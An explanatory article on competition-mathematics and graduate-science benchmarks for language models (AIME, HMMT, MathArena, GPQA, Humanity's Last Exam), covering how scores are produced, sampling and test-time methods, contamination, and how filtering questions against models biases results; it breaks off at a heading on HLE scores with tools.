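# Competition mathematics and graduate-level science benchmarks for language models, and their use in comparing test-time methods

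## What the benchmarks measure and how a score is produced

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions and a procedure for scoring a model's responses. Two kinds of question have become standard for testing reasoning. The first comes from mathematics contests for strong secondary-school students, chiefly the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The second consists of hard questions that specialists write in their own fields. GPQA is a multiple-choice set in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of subjects. Nearly all of these are final-answer questions, which are marked only on the number, expression or letter the model gives.

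Companies publish scores on these benchmarks when they release a model. Researchers also run the benchmarks to test methods that improve an existing model's answers by using more computation on each question. Both groups produce scores through the same steps, which a single contest question can illustrate.

### One question, from prompt to mark

The first problem on the second AIME paper of 2026 is about arithmetic sequences, in which each term differs from the one before by a fixed amount. The task is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME II Solutions* solves it by finding the possible common differences. The difference d must divide 24 − 4 = 20 and 34 − 4 = 30, so it divides 10, and it must be positive because the sequence has to increase from 4. That leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. The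 tenth term is 4 + 9d, which gives 13, 22, 49 and 94. Their sum, 178, is the reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct.

A model receives each problem in a prompt. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs models on new contests shortly after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues introduced it in *MathArena* (2025), and a later paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), gives its prompt for AIME 2026. The prompt contains two instructions, to put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that a program can easily find) and to give an integer from 0 to 999, followed by the problem.

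The model reads and writes this text in units called tokens. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or a symbol. The number 178 may be one token or three, depending on the model. In MathArena's 2025 runs, a contest question with its prompt was usually 140 to 200 tokens long. The responses varied far more in length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 542 tokens per question, while gpt-oss-20b averaged 44,214 at its high-effort setting.

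A model produces its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the software squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches one. At any ordinary setting, though, a different token early in the working can change everything that follows, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

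Most of the models that now lead these benchmarks are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of working before they answer. This training makes responses much longer and raises scores substantially. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2,462 tokens per response on MathArena's 2025 contests and scored 25.0% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, averaged 11,038 tokens and scored 70.0%. The working can be longer than necessary. *HMPO* (2026), a paper on shortening such chains, reproduces parts of a 35,965-character attempt at the sequence question. The model checks whether the difference could be a fraction or negative, whether term numbers could be negative and whether the sequence might wrap around, before giving the answer 178.

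After its working, the model writes a closing marker and then a response for the reader. A transcript of the same question in *MEMENTO* (2026) has several blocks of working, followed by the marker and a numbered solution. MathArena grades only the final response. A program converts the contents of the box into a mathematical expression and checks whether it equals the reference answer. If the format is wrong, the program prompts the model to restate its answer without reasoning about the problem again. A second language model also checks the answer, and people review every case where the two results differ. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports such differences for fewer than 1% of answers.

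In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini got this question wrong because it also allowed negative differences. The tenth terms for −1, −2, −5 and −10 sum to −146, so the model's total was 178 − 146 = 32, which it gave as 032. These differences should have been excluded, since with a difference of −1, for example, the sequence would reach 24 only at term number −19. A teacher might give this response most of the credit. On the benchmark it scores zero, while a response that reached 178 through two errors that cancelled out would get full marks.

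### From marks to a score

With one attempt at each question, the score would be the share of correct answers. Because the draw is random, the quantity of interest is usually pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the questions. If a model's chance of success on question i is pᵢ, then for n questions

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly. Evaluators therefore run each question k times, take the share of correct attempts and average over the questions. The result is mean@k, which some papers write avg@k. Take three questions on which a model's true chances are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Its pass@1 is 1.6/3, or 53.3%. Four attempts at each might produce 4, 3 and 0 correct answers, for a mean@4 of 7/12, or 58.3%. A second run might produce 4, 1 and 1, which is 50%. The model is the same in both runs, and mean@4 is only an estimate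 of the underlying figure. (It should not be confused with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any one of the k attempts is right.)

MathArena has each model attempt every question four times. The two AIME exams contain 30 questions in total, so a published score is the percentage correct out of 120 answers, and each answer changes it by 0.83 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025, which means 114 of its 120 answers were correct.

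The score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists several mistakes the MathArena team made in its own evaluations. Its older prompts contained the phrase "think step by step", which caused Gemini 3 Flash to stop reasoning too early and fail fairly easy problems. The team has since removed the phrase from all its prompts. Early services that hosted the gpt-oss models ignored the requested effort level and always used medium. On Project Euler, a set of problems that require programming, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 25% when limited to 20 uses of the code tool and 50% when limited to 200. Every model had the same limit, but it hurt some much more than others. Two scores for the same model from different sources may therefore not be comparable, because the prompt, the settings or the service that ran the model may differ.

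### Getting more from the same model

A test-time method is any way of using more computation to answer a question without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training. This computation is called test-time compute. Researchers measure it in tokens, samples (complete attempts), arithmetic operations or money, and which method uses less can depend on the measure.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the reasoning model o1, reports three scores for it on the 2024 AIME exams. The model averaged 74% with a single sample per problem. It reached 83% when its answer was the most common one among 64 samples, and 93% when a separate scoring function trained by OpenAI ranked 1,000 samples per problem. Which of these to use as o1's AIME score depends on what the reader wants to know, but only the 74% is a pass@1.

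The methods fall into a few families, which can be combined:

- Drawing several answers: the model attempts the question many times, and a rule such as a majority vote or a scoring model picks the answer to submit.
- Reasoning longer: the model writes more working within a single attempt, because of a higher effort setting or a prompt or program that keeps it going.
- Revising: the model, or another one, criticises a draft answer and the model then rewrites it.

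The effort setting can affect a score as much as changing the model. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.7% at low effort, 84.2% at medium and 91.7% at high. Across MathArena's final-answer contests, its average response grew from 2,433 tokens at low effort to 6,549 at medium.

The sequence question shows why the choice of family matters. In the experiment where o3-mini answered 032, the three models' first answers were 032, 178 and 032, so a majority vote would have submitted the wrong number. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4, which had the right answer, went through the steps and pointed out the impossible term number, and the other two models changed their answers to 178. The paper chose this single case to show its method at its best, and a confident critic with a wrong answer could presumably mislead the other models. Still, the case shows that voting and revision can fail on different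 questions.

### Why mathematics and science

The most practical reason for using these questions is that their answers are easy to check. A program can compare two integers with almost no computation, whereas a written proof needs expert readers. For the proof contests in their 2025 study, Balunovic and colleagues had two human judges mark each solution. Their evaluation of more than 50 models across seven competitions cost about $2,000 in usage charges. Easy checking matters even more for test-time methods, where a single experiment can involve thousands of attempts. The answer format also makes a blind guess on AIME correct only one time in a thousand, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice question with four options.

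Contest questions also have known difficulty levels. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* uses a rough scale on which 1 is an easy word problem and 10 is the hardest problem ever set in a high-school contest. AIME problems fall between 2 and 6 on this scale, and HMMT problems between 5 and 6. A problem set that spans several levels can measure progress in both weak and strong models, at least until the strong models solve every problem.

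Models' scores can also be compared with human results. Balunovic and colleagues report that the top 1% of contestants scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and found that o1 did better than they did. Such comparisons appeal largely because they are easy to understand, but they are harder to interpret, since a contestant has one attempt and a few hours, and has read far less text than a model is trained on.

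The benchmarks in use have changed quickly as models improved. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, which draws on high-school contests, both date from 2021, and the best accuracy first reported on MATH was only 6.2%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how benchmarks are replaced. Models start below 50%, scores climb and level off at around 90–95%, and researchers then attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move to something harder. By September 2024 OpenAI considered that GSM8K and MATH no longer separated the leading models, and it turned to AIME, on which its earlier model GPT-4o solved only 12% of the problems. GPQA, published in 2023, had already raised the science questions to graduate level. FrontierMath followed in 2024 with problems that draw on research mathematics, and Humanity's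 Last Exam in 2025 with a prize pool of $500,000 to attract hard questions. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and *Beyond Benchmarks* concluded that neither still separated the leading models, but that both remained useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring what new methods add.

### Three uses of one number

People use benchmark scores to rank models, to rank methods on a single model, or to claim that a model has some ability. A score that is good evidence for one of these purposes can be poor evidence for another.

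Ranking models requires giving them all the same questions, under settings that suit each one, and a gap between scores that is larger than chance would produce. The absolute scores matter less, because a few wrong reference answers lower every model's score by roughly the same amount and leave the order unchanged. It is a more serious problem if one developer's training data included the questions and another's did not, because the ranking then partly reflects the data. In the 2025 MathArena results, the top three models, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4, were within one percentage point of each other, and each had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the scores do not establish an order among them.

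Comparing methods on the same model removes some of these difficulties, because the model's training data is the same for both methods. The comparison must still account for compute, because a method that uses 64 attempts ought to beat a single attempt. The useful question is whether it beats other ways of using 64 attempts. The model's score must also have room to improve. If a model already scores 97%, the best possible method can add only three points, or about one AIME question, so researchers tend to test methods on weaker models and hope that the results carry over. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a gain on another. A 64-sample vote raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3% on AIME but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, and it slightly lowered the score on GPQA Diamond's biology questions.

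The most demanding use of a score is to claim that a model has an ability. The absolute score matters here, so wrong reference answers and questions the model has already seen directly weaken the claim. There must also be some reason to think that the questions require that ability. Balunovic and colleagues warn that a model can reach a correct final answer by recognising a pattern or trying every possibility, without the reasoning a contestant would need. When OpenAI reported that o1 had outscored the PhD experts, it wrote that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. A more recent result gives some support to this caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 85.8% on MathArena's final-answer problems in 2026, but 16.2% when the same team asked it to prove research-level statements that they had altered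 to make them false, because in most cases it offered a proof.

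## Competition mathematics as a test set

Most of the mathematics questions in these benchmarks come from a few secondary-school contests, nearly all of them American. The contests differ in difficulty and answer format, so percentage scores from different contests may not be comparable.

### The contests and the collections

MATH, one of the oldest contest sets still in use, contains 12,500 high-school contest problems. An average computer science PhD student scored around 40% on it, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Many researchers now use only MATH-500, a 500-question subset that costs less to run, but it no longer separates strong models. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, reports that frontier systems score in the high eighties and nineties on its easier parts, including MATH-500.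 A good score on MATH-500 also doesn't guarantee a good score on harder contests. InnoSpark-235B, a model specialised for education, scored 81.0% on MATH-500 but between 13.3% and 20.0% on the AIME papers of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

AIME is the middle stage of a series run by the Mathematical Association of America. Students first take the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are multiple-choice exams. About the top 5% on the AMC 12, the exam for the oldest age group, may then take AIME. Strong results on AIME lead to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write full proofs. There are two AIME exams a year, AIME I and AIME II, each with 15 questions of increasing difficulty and integer answers from 0 to 999. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, gives the historical median as 4 to 6 correct answers.

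HMMT began in 1998 and holds tournaments each November and February. Its answers can be fractions, roots or other expressions, and its February questions are harder on average than AIME's. In the 2025 results of Balunovic and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% on AIME and 41.7% on HMMT. Two other university contests, Brown's BRUMO and Carnegie Mellon's CMIMC, provide similar questions. Compared with their HMMT results, nearly all models did better on BRUMO's 30 questions from 2025, and most did worse on CMIMC's 40.

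Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench are collections of problems from past olympiads. Both are larger than a single contest and allow more kinds of answer. OlympiadBench covers several subjects in two languages, and some of its problems include images, so researchers can choose a subset, such as the text-only English mathematics questions that *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes. However, the problems in both collections have been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them.

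### One AIME question

The first problem on the first AIME paper of 2025 is to find the sum of all whole-number bases greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97.

In base b, the digits 17 stand for b + 7 and the digits 97 stand for 9b + 7. The solver therefore needs the values of b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) = 9b + 63,

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56.

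The term 9(b + 7) is a multiple of b + 7, so b + 7 must also divide 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Because b is at least 10, b + 7 is at least 17, which leaves only 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is their sum, 70.

The problem requires only school algebra. The hard part is finding a way to rewrite the condition so that an endless search over bases becomes a check of eight numbers. A solver who misses this can still try the bases one at a time and will find both solutions within 40 trials, although the trials don't prove that there are no more. Few contestants would have the patience for this, but a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens per question could easily do it, and the correct answer, 70, can come from either method.

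Later questions combine more steps. On Epoch AI's ten-point difficulty scale, questions 1 to 3 rate 2, questions 4 to 6 rate 3, questions 7 to 10 rate 4, questions 11 to 13 rate 5, and the last two rate 6. These ratings reflect difficulty for people, and the order may differ for models. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) graded six models on problems in the style of an undergraduate contest and found that their scores did not follow the human ratings. It suggests that models may do well on problems that need long calculation or recall, which people tend to rate as hard.

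Accuracy also varies by subject. In their 2025 study, Balunovic and colleagues found average accuracies of 68.6% in number theory, 64.5% in algebra, 55.5% in geometry and 48.8% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, across all models and all four final-answer contests. They attribute the gap to the standard techniques that work for much of algebra and number theory. Most of the correct geometry solutions relied on coordinates and calculation rather than geometric insight.

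### Why contests suit testing, and what they leave out

Contest organisers vet problems for novelty because a contestant who had seen one before would have an unfair advantage. Evaluators benefit from this vetting too, but it is imperfect. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. These included the question about bases, which someone had asked in almost the same form on Quora. Most of the nine were easy, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

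The contests also produce new problems every year. A model released before an exam cannot have trained on it, a guarantee that no fixed collection of problems can offer for long. Thousands of people take the same exams, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. A median AIME score of 4 to 6 out of 15, for example, is 27–40% among students who already did well enough on the AMC to qualify.

The same features make contests a narrow sample of mathematics. AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, an average of 12 minutes each. Someone has already solved every problem, stated it completely and confirmed that it has one answer. A mathematician building a theory has to decide which definitions to make and which questions to ask. A project may take months, and the original question may turn out to be badly posed. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing, explaining ideas clearly and working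 interactively with a user among the skills MathArena does not measure. Contest scores, high or low, are weak evidence of how well a model would do such work.

Requiring short answers narrows the sample further, because it excludes questions whose solution is a proof or a construction. Few problems in the contest sets require looking at a picture. Vals AI left out the few AIME diagrams because the text contained all the necessary information. To test visual reasoning, the MathArena team uses Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice contest for younger pupils, and gives each problem to the model as an image. People find Kangaroo much easier than AIME, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on it (72.3%) than its average on the final-answer contest sets (78.3%).

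### How MathArena runs a contest

MathArena uses contests that are well regarded and hard enough to challenge current models. Its 2025 selection includes AIME, HMMT, CMIMC and BRUMO, which together have 130 final-answer questions, as well as two proof contests and Project Euler.

The team then copies the problems into a standard template and checks each one by hand for typing errors and inconsistencies. For AIME 2026, it took the text from the Art of Problem Solving website. For HMMT February 2026, it ran the official PDFs through DeepSeek-OCR-2, a model that converts page images into text, and corrected the output by hand. It dropped problems unsuited to final-answer marking, leaving 33. The checking matters because one misread exponent in a set this small can lower every model's score by three percentage points.

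To be included in the 2025 study, a model had to be a contender for the top score, the best result among models with downloadable weights, or the best accuracy at its price. The team runs each model with the settings its developer recommends and does not tune them, since tuning could fit the settings to the contest. If the developer has published scores, the team first tries to reproduce them and withholds its own results until it can explain any difference.

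The runs begin between a few hours and a few days after the contest. Adding new data to a model takes much longer, so the questions are very unlikely to be in the training data of a model that is already public. Each model attempts every question four times, and its score is the mean over those attempts, with no voting or other selection among the answers. The team publishes the results and the full responses on its website.

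This timing protects only the models that exist when the contest takes place. GPT-5, which led the 2025 results, came out in August 2025, six months after AIME and HMMT. The website marks models released after a contest, but readers who see only the headline score will miss the warning.

Running every model on every set would cost too much, so the results have gaps. *Beyond Benchmarks* fills them using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model m has an ability θₘ. Each question q has a difficulty d_q and a discrimination α_q, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

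p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_q(θₘ − d_q))).

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If α_q is 2 and the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, the probability is 88%. The team fits these values to the answers it has and averages the probabilities over all the questions, so a model's overall score on the platform can include estimates for sets it never attempted.

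### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives selected 2025 results from Balunovic and colleagues, in per cent. They are now of historical interest, but they show how the same models did on four contests.

| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 95.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
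| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 58.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 67.5 | 90.8 | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| Top 1% of human entrants | 84.4 | 66.8 | – | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average of the 12 models in the study's main comparison but still roughly matched the top 1% of human entrants. Price had little to do with rank near the top. GPT-5 finished two points ahead of gpt-oss-120b but cost $4.83 per contest, compared with $0.21 for gpt-oss-120b.

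Epoch AI found that several models scored above 95% on the 2025 AIME at every difficulty rating from 2 to 5, which covers questions 1 to 13. On the last two questions of each paper, GPT-5 scored 69%, or 11 correct answers in 16 attempts. It solved all four of those questions at least once, so Epoch AI attributed its errors to a lack of reliability rather than ability. Majority voting, a test-time method, can correct such errors if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

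By 2026 the leading models had almost no room left to improve on these tests. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, with about four wrong answers on each, out of 120 and 132. Vals AI has stopped running its AIME test, which used the 2024 and 2025 papers with eight attempts at each of the 60 questions. In its last results, from April 2026, 12 models scored above 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 98.13% and Claude Opus 4.5 twelfth with 95.42%, a difference of 13 answers out of 480. Developers still report AIME scores. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes AIME 2026 among the headline results for a 688-billion-parameter model, next to Apex, a set that the MathArena team selected for its difficulty.

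### Agreement between contests and between years

If each contest ranked the models differently, a single one would be a poor guide. Balunovic and colleagues checked this with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. For n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two contests. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. AIME, HMMT and CMIMC all showed correlations above 0.8.

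One contest is enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but not to rank the leaders. Among the five models in the table, GPT-5 is first on both AIME and CMIMC, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and gpt-oss-120b swap second and third place, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swap fourth and fifth. Four of the rank differences are 1, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That correlation is high, but it still allows rankings to change considerably between contests. In the full results, GPT-5 came first on AIME and CMIMC but sixth on HMMT and joint seventh on BRUMO.

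A second contest can also expose a failed run. Qwen3-A22B-2507-Think scored 92.5% on AIME, the third-highest result, but 45.8% on BRUMO, the lowest of 32 models. No other model scored more than five points lower on BRUMO than on AIME, so a technical fault seems more likely than a weakness in mathematics.

Difficulty also changes from one AIME to the next, and Vals AI warns that scores can differ considerably between the 2024 and 2025 papers. Comparing models with human contestants adjusts for this. A model that matches a 90th-percentile contestant on the 2025 paper should do the same on the 2024 paper if its ability is the same on both. Balunovic and colleagues found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from human results, which they attribute to prior exposure to the questions. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT.

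### Which editions researchers still use

Researchers who develop new methods mostly test them on small models, for which these contests are still hard. An 8B model has eight billion parameters, or weights. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a training method mainly on models from 0.6B to 8B, using AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 and HMMT February 2025. Before the extra training, Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B averaged 53.5% with long reasoning switched on and 15.8% with it off. Scores in that range can rise or fall, and in the matched reasoning setting the training lowered the average to 50.7%. In *USA*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also studied training, using AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2026. Before training, their 1.7B and 4B models averaged 15.1% and 36.8% over the two contests with a code interpreter available.

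Research on test-time methods uses largely the same exams. *Compare to Correct* (2026), which proposes a way to improve voting, tests Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes its 60 questions from AIME 2025 and 2026 from MathArena.

Older AIME questions have become harder to use as test data because many now appear in training sets. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) pools 135 AIME questions from 2022 to 2026 and also reports results without those that overlap with its training or validation data. This exclusion leaves only two of the 30 questions from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023, but keeps all 60 from 2024 and 2025. Most of the overlap is with DAPO, a training set that several other groups also use.

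A few papers use problems well outside this range of difficulty. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses 200 problems from MATH-500, on which its main model scored 59% with a single attempt. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses AMO-Bench-P and IMO-AnswerBench, two sets of olympiad-level questions with short answers.

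## Science questions written by experts: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Graduate-level science has no yearly contests to supply new questions, so specialists have to write them. The answers also need checking, which few other people can do. GPQA checked its questions by trying each one on people. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) first tried each question on language models, then sent the ones that the models failed to human reviewers.

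### Making GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers intended it for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They wanted questions difficult enough for studies of much more capable future models, as the blogger Doug Belshaw notes in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*. Such studies need questions that experts can answer but capable outsiders cannot, even with a search engine. An outsider can then act as the supervisor, and researchers can measure whether a given method helps that person judge a model's answers.

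David Rein, GPQA's first author, describes how the questions were written and tested in a post on NYU's website. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once before another expert tried it. Three non-experts with web access also attempted each question. They were PhD candidates in other fields, according to From the New World, a newsletter that criticises how companies use the benchmark.

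The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimated 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert attempts, for a total of two hours, or nearly $200 per question. The non-experts actually averaged more than 35 minutes per question, partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. The whole project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary. Recruitment was also a constraint, since the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and are not looking for extra income.

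### The human scores and the Diamond rule

The expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The other 35% includes both bad questions and experts' mistakes on good ones. Rein's team read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the validator admitted or described a mistake. One validator called their error on a quantum computing question careless, explaining that checking two mathematical conditions would have eliminated the wrong options. Counting these cases as agreement adds about 9 points, which raises expert agreement to 74%. The non-experts scored 34%, nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

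Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question had to meet two conditions to be included:

- Both expert validators answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- At most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

The first condition comes from Rein's NYU post and the second from *GPQA Diamond*, Vals AI's page of results for the subset. Rein still expects some of the 198 questions to contain mistakes, because an expert can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reason.

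Human scores are often reported for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another results page, gives 65% and 34% as the experts' and non-experts' accuracy on Diamond. Rein's 65% is for all the questions the team collected, before any selection. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond either, because the non-experts' accuracy is at most 33.3% if no more than one of the three answered each question correctly. The validators' scores on Diamond would not be a fair baseline anyway, because their answers determined which questions were selected. A fair comparison needs new people, such as the PhD experts OpenAI recruited when it tested o1.

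### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in 2023, much closer to the non-experts than to the experts. In Vals AI's runs on Diamond, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%. OpenAI's later models reached 50.3% (GPT-4o, in its May 2024 version), 73.2% (o1), 85.6% (GPT-5) and 95.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol). As of September 2026, the highest score on Vals AI's list is 95.45%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI asks each of the 198 questions twice, once with five worked examples in the prompt and once without, so the gap between first and second place appears to be one answer out of 396. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis' page, 96.3%, equivalent to about seven wrong answers out of 198.

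The benchmark has little left to measure at that level. Vals AI has archived it and no longer runs it on new models. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also considered it saturated when Claude Fable 5 scored 94%.

GPQA Diamond scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI obtained an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of three points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, which testers often don't report in enough detail to identify the cause. The difference is nearly as large as the gap between o1 and GPT-5 on Vals AI's list.

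### Making Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, started HLE with an open call for questions. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the process. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

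Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. If the question had no image, they also had to try it on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

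Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers and reviewers chose the questions in a second round. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) announced a public set of 3,000 questions. The organisers then offered rewards for reports of errors. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the final set, from April 2025, has 2,500 questions.

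The organisers also keep a private set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones or had its training adjusted to them. The organisers made a second private set from thousands more submissions that arrived after the release.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The next largest category is biology and medicine, at 11%. About three-quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice with five or more options. About 14% include an image. The examples in the *Nature* paper include abstract mathematics, the translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, and a question about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

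### What filtering against models does

The filter nearly guarantees a low score for the models used in it. Suppose it uses one model and a pool of 100 questions. The model always solves 30 of them, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 50, so it scores 40% on average. The filter removes the 30 easy questions and, on average, ten of the 20 uncertain ones, which leaves 60. If the model tries these again, it will solve about five and score about 8%, although its ability has not changed.

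HLE's launch scores fit this pattern. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* attributes the correct answers to randomness and lucky guesses, and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The filter does not fully explain the low scores, since DeepSeek-R1 was not one of the filtering models and still scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. The questions were hard for models of that generation, or at least hard in ways that those models had in common.

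Filtering also favours questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. A sound question passes only if the models can't solve it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers and 190 drafts pass the filter, about the ratio of 13,000 to 70,000. If all 50 flawed drafts pass, their share rises from 5% of the drafts to 26% of the questions that pass. The 5% is invented, and many of the 70,000 attempts were presumably revisions of the same questions. But the share rises whenever flawed questions pass more often than sound ones, and it rises further as models improve, because fewer sound questions pass.

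Human reviewers then have to find the flawed questions. HLE's reviewers mainly checked submissions against the guidelines and did not have to verify every solution in full. A later audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. GPQA Diamond is better protected against such errors because at least one independent expert had to arrive at the writer's answer.

*SuperGPQA* (2025), which describes a much larger set of graduate-level questions, treats the same signal as a warning. It reports that a question was highly suspicious if several models chose the same wrong option, and that experts solved such questions again with web access. The questions were not always flawed, however, and often the models seemed to have memorised a faulty solution from an exercise website.

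Obscure questions also pass the filter easily. A model may fail a question because it requires a long derivation or because the necessary fact appears only in one old monograph, and the filter does not separate the two cases. HLE's rules allowed questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs. The hummingbird question may require some anatomical reasoning, but it mostly requires knowledge gained by dissecting the bird or reading a paper based on such a dissection.

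The filter also makes the models look more overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, and most models were often very confident and wrong. Some of this must come from the selection. A perfectly calibrated model is right on about 80% of the questions on which it reports 80% confidence. The filter keeps only the 20% it got wrong, and on those the model will still tend to report 80% confidence but will nearly always be wrong. This effect applies most directly to the models used for filtering. GPT-5 was not one of them, and its calibration error was 50%, compared with 89% for GPT-4o.

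### HLE scores with and without tools

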